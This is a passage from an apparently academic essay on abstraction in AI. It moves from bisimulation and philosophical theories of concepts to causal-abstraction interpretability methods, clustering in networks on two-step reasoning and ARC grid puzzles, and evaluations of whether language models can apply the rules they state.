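Two states in the same group must give the same rewards and have the same chance of leading to each group. Computer scientists call a grouping that meets this condition a bisimulation.

Suppose a courier can take a parcel to an office by bus from either of two stops. The bus may arrive at the office's north or south entrance, or break down.

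| | North entrance | South entrance | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stop B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If delivering the parcel to either entrance earns 10, the planner can group the entrances. Both stops then lead to that group with probability 0.9, so the planner can group the stops too, even though their probabilities of leading to each entrance differ. Waiting at either stop is worth 9.

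Now suppose the parcel is so heavy that only the north entrance can accept it. The entrances no longer earn the same reward, so the planner has to separate them. It then has to separate the stops too, because Stop A leads to the north entrance with a probability of 0.6 and Stop B with a probability of 0.2. Waiting at A is therefore worth 6 and waiting at B is worth 2, even though the stops look the same as before and waiting at either one still earns nothing immediately. A planner that kept the stops merged and averaged over them would value both at 4, and might send the courier to B because it was closer.

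A program can find the right groups by working backwards in this way. It starts by grouping states with the same rewards, splits any group whose members have different chances of reaching some other group, and repeats until nothing needs splitting. Unlike k-means, which groups items by their features, this procedure groups states by what they lead to. It would separate even two stops with chances of 0.90 and 0.89, so practical methods usually have to tolerate small differences.

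Shanahan and Mitchell (2022), in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define abstraction to include seeing that things are similar, forming a concept of them, and applying the concept to infer something new. They imagine a five-year-old, Josie, who has formed the concept of a journey from trips to the nursery and the supermarket. When she has to fetch a ring from a distant castle in a computer game, she matches the task to the parts of a journey, notices that a means of transport is missing, and knows to look for one.

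They also describe a test that required something similar. A reward sat on a pillar too high to reach, and the player had to push a box into the pillar to knock it off. Of the children who tried, aged six to ten, 42 percent succeeded, although their practice levels had never included an object on a pillar. None of the AI agents from a 2019 competition succeeded. The children had years of experience of knocking things over, while the agents had been exposed only to a small virtual world, so the gap doesn't come from abstraction alone. The result is also too old to be evidence about current AI systems.

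### Having a concept as being able to infer with it

Sellars and Brandom similarly held that having any concept requires mastering the inferences that involve it. Someone who understands "west" and "east" can go from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" without any further premise. For concepts of physical things, the inferences also cover what would happen under other conditions. A person who knows what a match is expects a dry one to light if struck, but not a wet one. Sellars titled a 1948 paper *Concepts as Involving Laws and Inconceivable without Them*.

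Mastering inferences doesn't guarantee that they are correct. Dummett's example is the wartime insult "Boche", which people applied to anyone German and took to imply that the person was cruel. The rule for applying the word was clear, but the inference was false. Doctors who measured total cholesterol accurately but expected any increase to cause heart disease made a similar mistake. By Brandom's standard they probably had the concept of total cholesterol, because they knew how to use it in reasoning. The causal condition is stricter than Brandom's standard because it requires the answers to match what would really happen. It is also narrower, because it doesn't cover inferences that involve no intervention, such as working out what is east of Pittsburgh.

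Critics of the inferential view, including Fodor, objected that it makes concepts too hard to share. A child and a vet draw very different inferences about dogs, so if a concept consists of all its inferences, they don't have the same concept of a dog. If only some inferences matter, someone has to say which ones. The causal condition avoids part of this problem by naming a set of interventions in advance, so the election model only has to be right about the advertisements. But someone still has to choose the set, and the choice depends on what the abstraction is for.

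### Causes in people's categories

People use causal knowledge when they sort things. In 2000 Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues told participants about roobans, imaginary animals that tend to eat fruit, have sticky feet and build nests in trees. They explained that sugar from the fruit makes the feet sticky, and that sticky feet help the animals climb. Participants then judged animals that each lacked one of these features. An animal that didn't eat fruit seemed less likely to be a rooban than one that didn't build nests, so the feature that caused the others counted for more.

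A similarity space that gives more weight to causes could describe this, but not what Bob Rehder and others found in later experiments, which is that people also care whether an animal's features fit together. An animal that eats fruit but has dry feet seems wrong, and a separate weight for each feature can't explain why.

Young children use causal information too. Also in 2000, Alison Gopnik and David Sobel showed children aged two to four a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks were placed on it. They called one of these blocks a "blicket" and asked for another. The children often picked a block that had also set off the machine, even when a different block looked more like the first.

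These experiments show that knowledge of causes affects how people group things, but not that people need it for every category. They also don't establish how well people can reason with the groups they form. In the experiment by Kessler and colleagues, some people reliably sorted systems by causal structure but were no better than the control group at steering them.

### Whether any network can count as running any algorithm

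Researchers also use the two-route condition to find out what a neural network is doing. They treat the network as the detailed model and an algorithm as the group-level one. Take the hierarchical equality task, in which a network judges whether two pairs of objects match. A natural algorithm works out whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compares the two answers. To test whether a network works this way, researchers go through these steps:

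1. Give the network two apples and two cups. Both pairs are "same", so the answer is "match".
2. Give it another input, whose first pair is a shoe and a hat, and record the part of its activity that supposedly represents whether the first pair is the same.
3. Run the first input again, but replace that part of the activity with the recorded one.
4. Check the answer. In the algorithm, changing "same" to "different" for the first pair changes the answer to "no match", so the network's answer should change too.

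The share of such swaps in which the network agrees with the algorithm is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In most networks, the relevant part of the activity isn't a set of neurons. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, researchers who studied a network trained on this task could not find separate neurons for the algorithm's variables. Grouping neurons would not have been enough, and the researchers found the variables after rotating the space of activity so that each new axis mixed several neurons.

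The definition also allows mappings more complicated than a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, that some activity in each layer can produce any given answer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough mapping can work like a huge table that lists, for every possible swap, some activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The network itself may work in a completely different way, because the algorithm is in the mapping.

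In their experiments, even networks that couldn't do the task passed. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm had a single variable for the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible mapping, untrained language models with random weights agreed with the algorithm on 100 percent of swaps. On the task with matching pairs, a small untrained network reached over 80 percent.

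If every network passes, the test cannot distinguish a network that has an abstraction from one that doesn't. Philosophers had raised the same worry about computers. In 1992 John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition of running a program, the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules would match the program's steps. David Chalmers and others replied that a real implementation must also have the right causal structure, with separate parts of the system corresponding to separate parts of the program. Sutter and colleagues' result is harder to answer because their mappings meet causal conditions of this kind.

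One reply is to allow only simple mappings. Rotations and other linear mappings gave more sensible results with the sentences. In the largest language model (410 million parameters), agreement rose roughly as the model's ability did and came close to perfect only at the end of training. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter still and allows only linear mappings that never lengthen a vector.

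But restricted mappings can miss real structure. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small networks trained to repeat a sequence used a vector's direction to store each symbol's identity and its length to store the symbol's position. A linear mapping would miss this. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because linear mappings may overlook an algorithm that is there, while unrestricted ones find algorithms everywhere. Linear mappings aren't completely reliable either. Under them, the network sometimes matched the algorithm more often than it solved the task, which suggests that the mapping supplied part of the solution.

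In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard accept the theorem and are willing to count all these networks as implementing all these algorithms, but they deny that every implementation explains what a network does. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that weren't used to find the mapping. Suppose a child judges whether a pair of shapes matches a pair of faces by checking whether the two items in each pair are the same. The child should then be able to do this with up and down arrows too, as long as the child can tell them apart. We could not predict this from a table built only from shapes and faces.

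I think this reply is right, and Sutter and colleagues' own results support it. When they tested a flexible mapping on sentences with names that were not in the data used to fit it, its agreement with the algorithm was low. Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which linear mappings helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task. For example, the researchers changed the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira in a task where a model had to decide whether a price lay between two numbers.

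## What clusters inside neural networks show

A flexible enough mapping can make almost any network look as if it runs a given algorithm. Researchers who look for clusters avoid part of this problem because they only record a network's internal states and measure which ones lie close together. They still have to find out whether the network uses the clusters. Two studies measured both clustering and performance, one in small networks trained on invented facts and the other in larger models solving grid puzzles. In both studies, a network could have clear clusters and still get many answers wrong.

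### Two-step questions

Someone who knows that Ann's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Oslo can work out where Ann's mother was born. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers on questions of this form. They wanted to know what happens inside the network to the intermediate answer, Beth, which appears in neither the question nor the final answer.

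The facts were meaningless, so the network could not have learned any of them beforehand. The dataset had 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. Each fact leads from an entity and a relation to another entity. A two-step question gives an entity and two relations, such as (Ann, mother, birthplace). The network learned 38,000 of the facts both on their own and as parts of two-step questions. The other 2,000, the isolated facts, appeared only on their own.

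The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new two-step questions. It then began to answer new questions that combined two of the 38,000 facts. Much later it also answered questions whose first step was an isolated fact, but it never learned to answer those whose second step was an isolated fact.

To find where the network kept the intermediate answer, Ye and colleagues swapped internal states between questions:

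1. Give the network (Ann, mother, birthplace) and record its state in a middle layer at the word "mother".
2. Give it another question, such as (Dan, teacher, employer), and replace its state at "teacher" with the recorded one.
3. Check the answer. If the recorded state stands for Beth, the network should now name Beth's employer.

A swap that only disrupted the network would also change the answer, but rarely to Beth's employer. The swaps worked mostly in the middle layers at the first relation, and almost never while the network was still memorising.

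A more common way to look for an intermediate answer is to apply the network's own output step to an internal state and see which word comes out. During memorisation, this gave the right intermediate answer in 92.1 percent of cases for the 38,000 facts, although the network could not yet use those answers to work out new two-step questions.

The network doesn't seem to need a decodable state either. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed the 38,000 facts in their single form and kept the two-step questions. At first, the network could answer questions about some of the missing single facts, which suggests that its intermediate answers were decodable. It then lost this ability, even as its accuracy on two-step questions kept rising.

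### Measuring the clusters

Many questions pass through Beth, because she may be Ann's mother and also Carl's boss. Ye and colleagues collected the states from all such questions and measured how closely they pointed in the same direction. If $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ are the states for Beth that come from the 38,000 facts, and $c$ is their average, the cohesion score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, c).$$

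The alignment score compares the same centre $c$ with states from isolated facts. Suppose "Ann's mother" and "Carl's boss" both lead to Beth, and their states are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The centre is (1, 0) and the cohesion is about 0.98. If "Dan's neighbour" is an isolated fact that also leads to Beth but its state is (0, 1), its alignment is 0.

Averaged over all entities, cohesion rose as the network learned to answer new questions made from the 38,000 facts. Alignment rose later, along with accuracy on questions that began with an isolated fact. These changes match the timing of the network's success much better than decodability does.

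Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient. To answer a two-step question, a model needs a consistent representation of Beth and a way to get from Beth and "birthplace" to Oslo, and clustering provides only the representation. When they trained a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, cohesion settled early while accuracy was still improving. They report the same for three-step questions, but in their appendix they describe cohesion and accuracy as rising together on those questions, so the larger model is better evidence.

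The evidence that clustering is necessary is weaker. Alignment and accuracy rose together when 20 percent of the facts were isolated, and both stayed low when 50 or 70 percent were. But changing the mix of facts could also affect accuracy in ways that don't involve clustering. A direct test would scatter the states for Beth and change nothing else.

### Why the second step failed

Ye and colleagues also trained the network on some facts that appeared on their own and as first steps, but never as second steps. The network never learned to use them as second steps. If Beth is Ann's mother, it could answer that Beth was born in Oslo but still fail to answer where Ann's mother was born.

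This seems to happen because a Transformer of this kind processes its input from left to right. When it reaches "mother" in (Ann, mother, birthplace), it has not yet processed "birthplace", so its state is the same as for the single fact (Ann, mother). Training on the single fact therefore also trains the state used in the first step.

The second step gets no such help, because the single fact teaches the network to go from the written symbol "Beth" to Oslo, whereas a two-step question requires it to start from an internal state that stands for Beth. The network learned this only from two-step questions, one fact at a time, and it learned sooner for facts that were often used in the second step.

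This is a small example of premise 2, that a record of which cases go together does not contain the consequences of belonging to the group. The network had grouped "Ann's mother" with "Carl's boss", but it had to learn each consequence of being Beth separately. Once it had learned one, it applied that consequence to every route that led to the cluster, including routes through isolated facts it had never used in a two-step question. So the grouping saved the network a great deal of learning.

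### Sixteen hundred grid puzzles

In the ARC puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, and applies it to a new input. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 such puzzles, with 100 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "order".

A program builds each puzzle from a layout, a selector that picks out objects, and an action that changes them. Two puzzles can share an action and still belong to different concepts:

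| | First puzzle | Second puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A hollow rectangle with small objects around it and in it | The same |
| Selector | Objects inside the rectangle | Objects above the rectangle |
| Action | Colour them green | Colour them green |
| Intended concept | Inside and outside | Above and below |

The concepts are easy for people to recognise. An annotator who did not know the intended labels chose the right one for 96.75 percent of the puzzles.

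Mondorf and colleagues gave the puzzles to several open models and recorded the models' internal states after three example pairs. To measure clustering by action, they compared a puzzle with one that had the same action and one that had a different action, and checked whether its internal state was closer to that of the same-action puzzle. By chance, this would happen in 50 percent of comparisons. They repeated the test for layout, selector and concept.

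They also trained VARC, a much smaller network with 18 million parameters. VARC learns a separate list of 512 numbers for each puzzle, called the task embedding, and a shared network that produces the output grid. When tested, it receives only a new input grid and the puzzle's embedding, so the embedding has to contain whatever VARC has learned about that puzzle's rule.

| Label | Qwen3.5-27B | VARC |
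|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

The figures for Qwen3.5-27B come from the layer where clustering by action was strongest. In its early layers, the model grouped the puzzles mainly by layout. Puzzles with the same action might also look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the comparison using only visually similar pairs. Separation by action fell only to 71.6 percent, while a measure based on visual features alone reached about 60 percent.

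So the models grouped the puzzles more by what a solver has to do than by the concepts that the designers had in mind. This is reasonable, since a solver needs to know the action to draw the answer. But someone who knows only that a puzzle belongs with the colouring puzzles doesn't know which objects to colour. The vectors may still contain this information despite the low figure for selectors, because the distance between vectors depends mostly on their largest differences. In VARC, for example, puzzles that expand the edges of objects form one cluster, and within it the puzzles about objects inside a region are separate from those about objects outside.

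### Solving one input and solving ten

Each puzzle had ten test inputs. Qwen3.5-27B solved 63.48 percent of all inputs. It solved at least one input on 93.21 percent of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23.17 percent.

If the model had the same 63 percent chance on every input, it would solve all ten on only about 1 percent of puzzles. Its successes were therefore concentrated in certain puzzles, as expected if it had worked out some of the rules. Even a solver who has every rule right but slips on one input in seven would solve all ten on only about 21 percent of puzzles. But a single success is weak evidence that a solver has the rule, because colouring every object green gives the right answer whenever all the objects are inside the rectangle.

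VARC clustered more sharply by action than Qwen3.5-27B did, yet it solved only 17.59 percent of the inputs and all ten on 2 percent of the puzzles. With 24 training examples per puzzle instead of three, it solved 77.4 percent of the inputs and all ten on 58.3 percent of the puzzles, which was better than any of the larger models. (Those models had only three examples to work from, and no training on these puzzles.)

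This suggests that three examples were often enough for VARC to learn roughly what kind of change a puzzle involves, but not exactly when and where to make it. The two models' clustering figures are not directly comparable, because VARC's embedding represents only the puzzle, while a state in Qwen3.5-27B also represents the last symbol the model has read and helps predict the next one.

Mondorf and colleagues infer that the models form stable abstractions of operations, which generalise across diverse tasks. The evidence supports this fairly well if an abstraction is a partition. The support is less clear under a stricter definition, because they did not test for cross-condition generalisation, which means checking whether a boundary learned from some concepts carries over to others. They also accept that the clusters are only correlated with the models' behaviour.

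### Moving a state to another cluster

To test the link, Mondorf and colleagues suggest shifting a puzzle's representation towards another cluster and seeing whether the model then performs that cluster's operation. ConceptARC-100 would suit such a test well, because a program can work out what the new answer should be. It could go as follows:

1. Take a puzzle that colours the objects inside a rectangle.
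2. Subtract the average state for colouring puzzles from the average state for removal puzzles, and add the difference to the model's state for this puzzle.
3. Replace "colour" with "remove" in the puzzle's program to find the grid that the model should now draw.
4. Repeat the test with a random shift of the same size.

If the model removes the objects inside the rectangle, its position among the clusters controls which operation it performs without affecting which objects it chooses. If only the shift towards removal puzzles has this effect, damage to the model can't explain the effect. If no shift towards a cluster has any effect, the clusters may be a by-product of something else.

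*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that accuracy on ARC puzzles fell from 40 percent to zero when the network received a blank or random puzzle label instead of the right one. The network needed the right label, but it would also need it if the labels were arbitrary serial numbers with no clusters.

In *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested whether the content of a task vector matters. They used an existing image network to turn each grid into a vector, subtracted the input's vector from the output's, and averaged the differences over a puzzle's examples to get the task vector. A second network then generated an answer from a new input and the task vector. When they set the task vector to zero, 88 percent of the answers were exact copies of the input. With another puzzle's vector, the network usually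 changed the grid incorrectly, getting 40.1 percent of the cells right, compared with 70.2 percent with the correct vector. A fuller test would check whether the network was making the changes that the other puzzle called for.

VARC's designers normally train the whole network further on the examples of each new puzzle. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, found that accuracy hardly fell when they fixed VARC's embedding at zero or at random values during this training, because the rest of the network could adapt instead. They then tried training only the embedding first and the rest of the network afterwards.

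This organised the embeddings much better. When the researchers presented old training puzzles as if they were new, the original embedding was among the five nearest for 86 percent of them, compared with 6.5 percent under the usual procedure. Accuracy improved much less, from 53.8 to 55.2 percent on one set of puzzles and from 32.5 to 37.5 percent on another.

Deliège and colleagues also trained VARC on simple puzzles that move a single cell up to five squares in each direction. By adjusting only the embedding, they could get it to make new moves between those it had learned, but not beyond them. For example, VARC had learned to move a cell one and three squares to the right, but the researchers found no embedding that moved it four. They suspect the cause is the shared network, which had never learned to carry out such a move. Even when the embeddings form a grid that matches the moves,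 extending the grid doesn't enable the network to make moves beyond those it has learned.

### Steering language models

An experiment in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) is closer in form to the proposed test. It steered GPT-OSS-20B towards particular clusters while the model solved mathematics problems. Each cluster brought out a characteristic behaviour, such as checking a diagram in a problem about the area of a triangle. But steering failed on a problem that asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 61.

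In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied a block-stacking puzzle in which misleading words replace the names of the actions, so that "pick up" might become "attack". As the model QwQ-32B reasoned, its internal states for the same action under different names moved closer together. When the researchers took states from late in successful reasoning and inserted them early in the model's reasoning on other puzzles, accuracy rose from 33 percent to as much as 43 percent.

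This is good evidence that the states help. But when the researchers gave QwQ-32B's written reasoning to its base model, that model's states converged in much the same way, although it could solve almost none of the renamed puzzles on its own. The difference seems to be that QwQ-32B writes out the long reasoning during which the clusters form.

The study that most directly compares clustering with causing is *Causality ≠ Invariance*, by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026). They gave four language models examples of relations such as "opposite of", in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. They then ranked the models' attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that carry information from one word to another, in two ways:

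- by how well a head's outputs grouped the prompts by relation, whatever the format
- by how much a head's output raised the probability of the right answer when they copied it into a prompt with scrambled examples.

Of the ten heads in the model that grouped best by concept, at most one was also among the ten that did most to produce the answer.

The grouping heads could still make the model more likely to apply a relation, but only if that relation was already in the prompt. In one test, the prompt mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". Adding the output of the grouping heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever format that output came from. Adding the output of the answer-producing heads raised it by 56 points if that output came from English examples. If it came from multiple-choice examples, it raised the probability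 of an opening bracket by 53 points instead.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) describes more controlled experiments on networks trained on simple tasks, such as predicting the rolls of a loaded die. With three dice, the network's state lay among three points, one for each die, and moved towards the right point as the rolls accumulated. The researchers then set the state to random mixtures of the three points, and the network's predictions moved most of the way to those implied by each mixture. In these networks, a state's position among familiar tasks does control behaviour.

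Yan and colleagues next trained networks on three common dice and many rare ones, then tested them on dice that had not appeared in training. Removing the directions that separate the common dice eliminated all of the network's improvement from seeing earlier rolls of those dice, but only 12 percent of its improvement on new dice. Removing a different, nearly perpendicular set of directions eliminated 96 percent of the improvement on new dice and 4 percent on the common ones. The network identified common dice by their place among the clusters, but for new dice it relied on a running record of the rolls, stored almost entirely outside the space of those clusters. The researchers found a similar layout in most of the pretrained language models they examined, but they have not yet tested by intervention whether those models use it in the same way.

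## Testing one rule through several uses

Evidence from inside a network can be hard to interpret, but one can also test whether a system has a rule by its behaviour on several tasks. A solver that has the rule "colour the objects inside the rectangle green" should be able to draw the next grid, state the rule, notice when a grid breaks it, repair the mistake, and work backwards from a finished grid to one that could have produced it. A system that only knows which puzzles go together should fail at some of these tasks.

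### One puzzle and five uses

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles, in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system can learn a new skill from a few examples. The grids are up to 30 cells on a side, with ten possible colours, and the puzzles require no prior knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects, counting and simple geometry. Standard scoring checks only whether the solver's output grid is exactly right.

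In a puzzle with the label a85d4709, every grid has three rows of three cells, and each row contains one gray cell. The output fills each row with a single colour that depends on where the gray cell was. Say that left means red, middle means yellow and right means green. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, test five uses of such a rule besides the standard one:

| Use | Task | Example |
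|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program for the rule | Find the gray cell in each row and fill the row with the matching colour |
| Classification | Judge whether new pairs follow the rule | Reject a pair in which a row with gray on the right turns yellow |
| Generation | Make up a new pair | Gray on the left in all three rows, and an all-red output |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | Change the yellow row to green, or move its gray cell to the middle |
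| Inversion | Find an input for a given output | For red, red, green, put the gray cells left, left, right |

This rule is so simple that a solver could pass all five tests with a list of the three kinds of row and their colours. Such a list only groups the rows and attaches one consequence to each group. It would fail on wider grids, which need a rule like "left third, middle third, right third". The demonstrations also fit that broader rule but give a solver little reason to think of it.

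### Defining a concept and using it

The method comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which examines what a model's exam results show. An exam covers only a tiny share of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

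Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant example or statement *x* as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that, for every *f* in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*.$$

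A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the right interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers them correctly but has a wrong interpretation. Suppose people understood haikus in only two ways, as 5-7-5 or as 5-8-5. Asking whether a single 5-7-5 poem is a haiku would then be enough to test a person, but a model could accept that poem and also accept one with six syllables in the last line.

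Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models were right 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40 percent of the time both at writing an example under certain constraints and at editing one. When judging examples, they were wrong about 28 percent of the time. The paper reports this as a 55 percent failure rate because it doubles the share of wrong answers so that guessing counts as 100 percent.

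In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. To see how common such contradictions were, the researchers had models produce examples and non-examples of a concept and then judge them in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted what it had produced about 32 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. Yet DeepSeek-R1 had failed 39 percent of the constrained writing tasks. Its failures therefore look more like mistakes it repeats when checking its work than like conflicting ideas about a concept, although the extra constraints may have caused some of them.

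The framework assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the tasks they gave the models, though they list model errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. They concede that one might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. Adding some correct judgements to the keystone questions improved the models' later results only modestly. In Kessler and colleagues' experiment, some people could reliably recognise causal structures but not steer systems that had them, so people also show gaps between one use and another.

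### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can also produce the right grid from a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, the hand-made predecessor of ConceptARC-100. ConceptARC has 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 concepts. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 received the grids as rows of digits, each digit standing for a colour, and had to return both the output grid and the rule in words.

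In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by the digits that represented them and chose the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the digits happened to be assigned to colours.

In another puzzle, the solver has to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its visible cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. This rule works for all the puzzle's test grids, because covered shapes have cells missing. It would fail for a diagonal line of four cells on top of a four-by-four square. The line has a density of 0.25 and the square, with four cells covered, has a density of 0.75, so the rule would put the line at the bottom.

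Working from digits, o3 got 77.1 percent of the output grids right, slightly more than the 73.0 percent for people, who saw coloured pictures. But about 32 percent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7 percent for people. When o3 could also run Python code, it scored 75.6 percent, and the share with such rules was about 27 percent. The rules mostly seem to reflect how the models solved the puzzles, since more than 90 percent of the grids matched the rule that came with them.

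The comparison with people is less clear than these figures make it seem. About 19 percent of the rules that people gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify, and leaving these out raises the human share to 8.9 percent. Nobody had collected people's rules for their wrong grids. Across all the test grids, o3 with Python gave both a correct grid and the intended rule about 55 percent of the time. People did so at least 54 percent of the time, or about 67 percent if their unclassified rules matched the intended rule as often as the classified ones.

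It can also be hard to say which rules miss the concept. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to erase any magenta cell that touches a black region connected to the edge of the grid. Being connected to the edge is close to what a mathematician would mean by "outside", though Beger and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for the intended idea. The rule still has a flaw that a person's rule probably wouldn't have. If a solid magenta square three cells wide lay outside the enclosure, the rule would erase its border and leave the middle cell.

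When the models saw pictures instead of digits, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. With Python, o3 stated the rule for 40.0 percent of the test grids but solved only 29.2 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stated it for 23.5 percent but solved only 5.8 percent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly in the wrong place. Accuracy on output grids can therefore underestimate how well a solver grasps the rule, as well as overestimate it.

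In a preliminary experiment, the same team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle's rule unchanged. In two runs on ARC's public evaluation puzzles, GPT-5.2's scores fell from 77 and 81 percent to 63 and 67 percent. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits during training. That seems likely, but the result doesn't show that the model lacked the rules for the puzzles it now got wrong, because someone who understands long division would also make more mistakes in an unfamiliar notation.

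### All five uses together

Beger, Yi and Mitchell gave the full set of tests to five models, using the 400 public training puzzles from ARC. For each puzzle they had one program that generates new pairs and another that checks whether a pair follows the rule. They also wrote 50 new puzzles. A model passed a puzzle only if it succeeded at all five uses. To succeed at classification, it had to judge five pairs without a mistake.

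| Model | Output grid | All five uses | All five, if independent | New puzzles: output grid | New puzzles: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

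Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on output grids but did as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on all five uses, so the standard score doesn't reliably show how flexibly a model can use a rule. The models had probably seen many of the public puzzles in training, which may partly explain why they did much worse on the new ones.

Some of the drop occurs because a solver is less likely to pass every test than any single one. A solver with a 90 percent chance on each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59 percent of the time. The "if independent" column shows the result of this calculation for each model's actual scores, and every model did better than its calculated figure. We would expect this if some puzzles are easy in every format and others are hard in every format.

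The five tests also differ in difficulty. Producing an output grid takes one correct answer, whereas the program in the definition test has to be right on the demonstrations, the test grid and about 300 other inputs. A program that handled 99 percent of inputs correctly would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting 300 random ones all right. On the new puzzles, every model scored lowest on definition, between 6 and 25 percent. No model can pass all five tests more often than it passes the hardest one, so even a model that used its own programs with perfect consistency would have passed all five on at most 25 percent of these puzzles. The models had more trouble finding a fully general rule than using it in several ways.

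To separate the effect of varying the uses from chance failures, Beger, Yi and Mitchell retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials with five different uses, compared with 20.2 percent when the same use was repeated five times. They therefore recommend testing different uses. But most of the failures evidently appear even without a change of use, because the model is somewhat unreliable at each one. When they left out generation, the noisiest test, the two rates were almost equal, at 15.0 and 14.4 percent.

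### When a model contradicts its own program

Comparing a model's program with its other answers gives the most direct evidence that the model can have a rule and not use it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell examined cases where a model's program solved both the demonstrations and the test grid of a public puzzle. When the model made a mistake in classification, generation or inversion in these cases, the mistake agreed with its program only 21.1 percent of the time. So most mistakes did not come from consistently applying a slightly wrong rule.

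This figure is a poor measure of how often the models contradicted themselves, though. A wrong answer can agree with a program only if the program is wrong about the same case, which should be rare for programs that had already passed several checks. The counts behind the figure are more informative. Models with such a program got about 7 percent of the classification judgements wrong, 16 percent of the generated pairs and 10 percent of the inversions. Across all these answers, about 7 percent were mistakes that the model's own program would have avoided. For inversion, about half of the mistakes matched the program, so some of the models' misunderstandings were consistent.

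The set-up also made contradictions more likely. Each question came in a new conversation, so the model didn't have the program it had written earlier and had to infer the rule again from the demonstrations. This is like asking five equally good students one question each, rather than asking one student to use a rule in five ways. A fairer test of whether the model can use a rule would give it its own program first and then ask the other questions.

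A solver that can state the rule precisely, as a program it can run, needs little more for most of the other uses. It can classify a pair by running the program on the input and comparing the result with the output. It can generate a pair by making up an input and running the program on it, and it can often repair a pair by recalculating the output. Inverting the rule may require a search, but the puzzle with the gray cells has only 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, possible inputs to try.

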